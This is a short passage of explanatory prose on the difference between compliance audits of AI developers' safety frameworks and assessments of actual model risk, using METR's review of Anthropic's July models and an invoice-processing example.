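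A company can also fail to comply without making its model any more dangerous, for example by missing a deadline for updating its framework.

METR's review of Anthropic's July models judged that the risk was low but that the warning threshold may have been crossed. The finding on risk alone would not have revealed a possible failure of the company's warning system. Without that finding, though, readers might have thought the models more dangerous than METR did.

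Compliance audits are still worth having, because a framework that nobody checks is only a statement of intentions. If an auditor confirmed that the agent's developer had followed its framework, the manager with 200 invoices would have better grounds to believe what the developer published about catastrophic risk. But she would learn almost nothing about whether the agent reads delivery notes correctly, because neither the framework nor the audit has to cover that.
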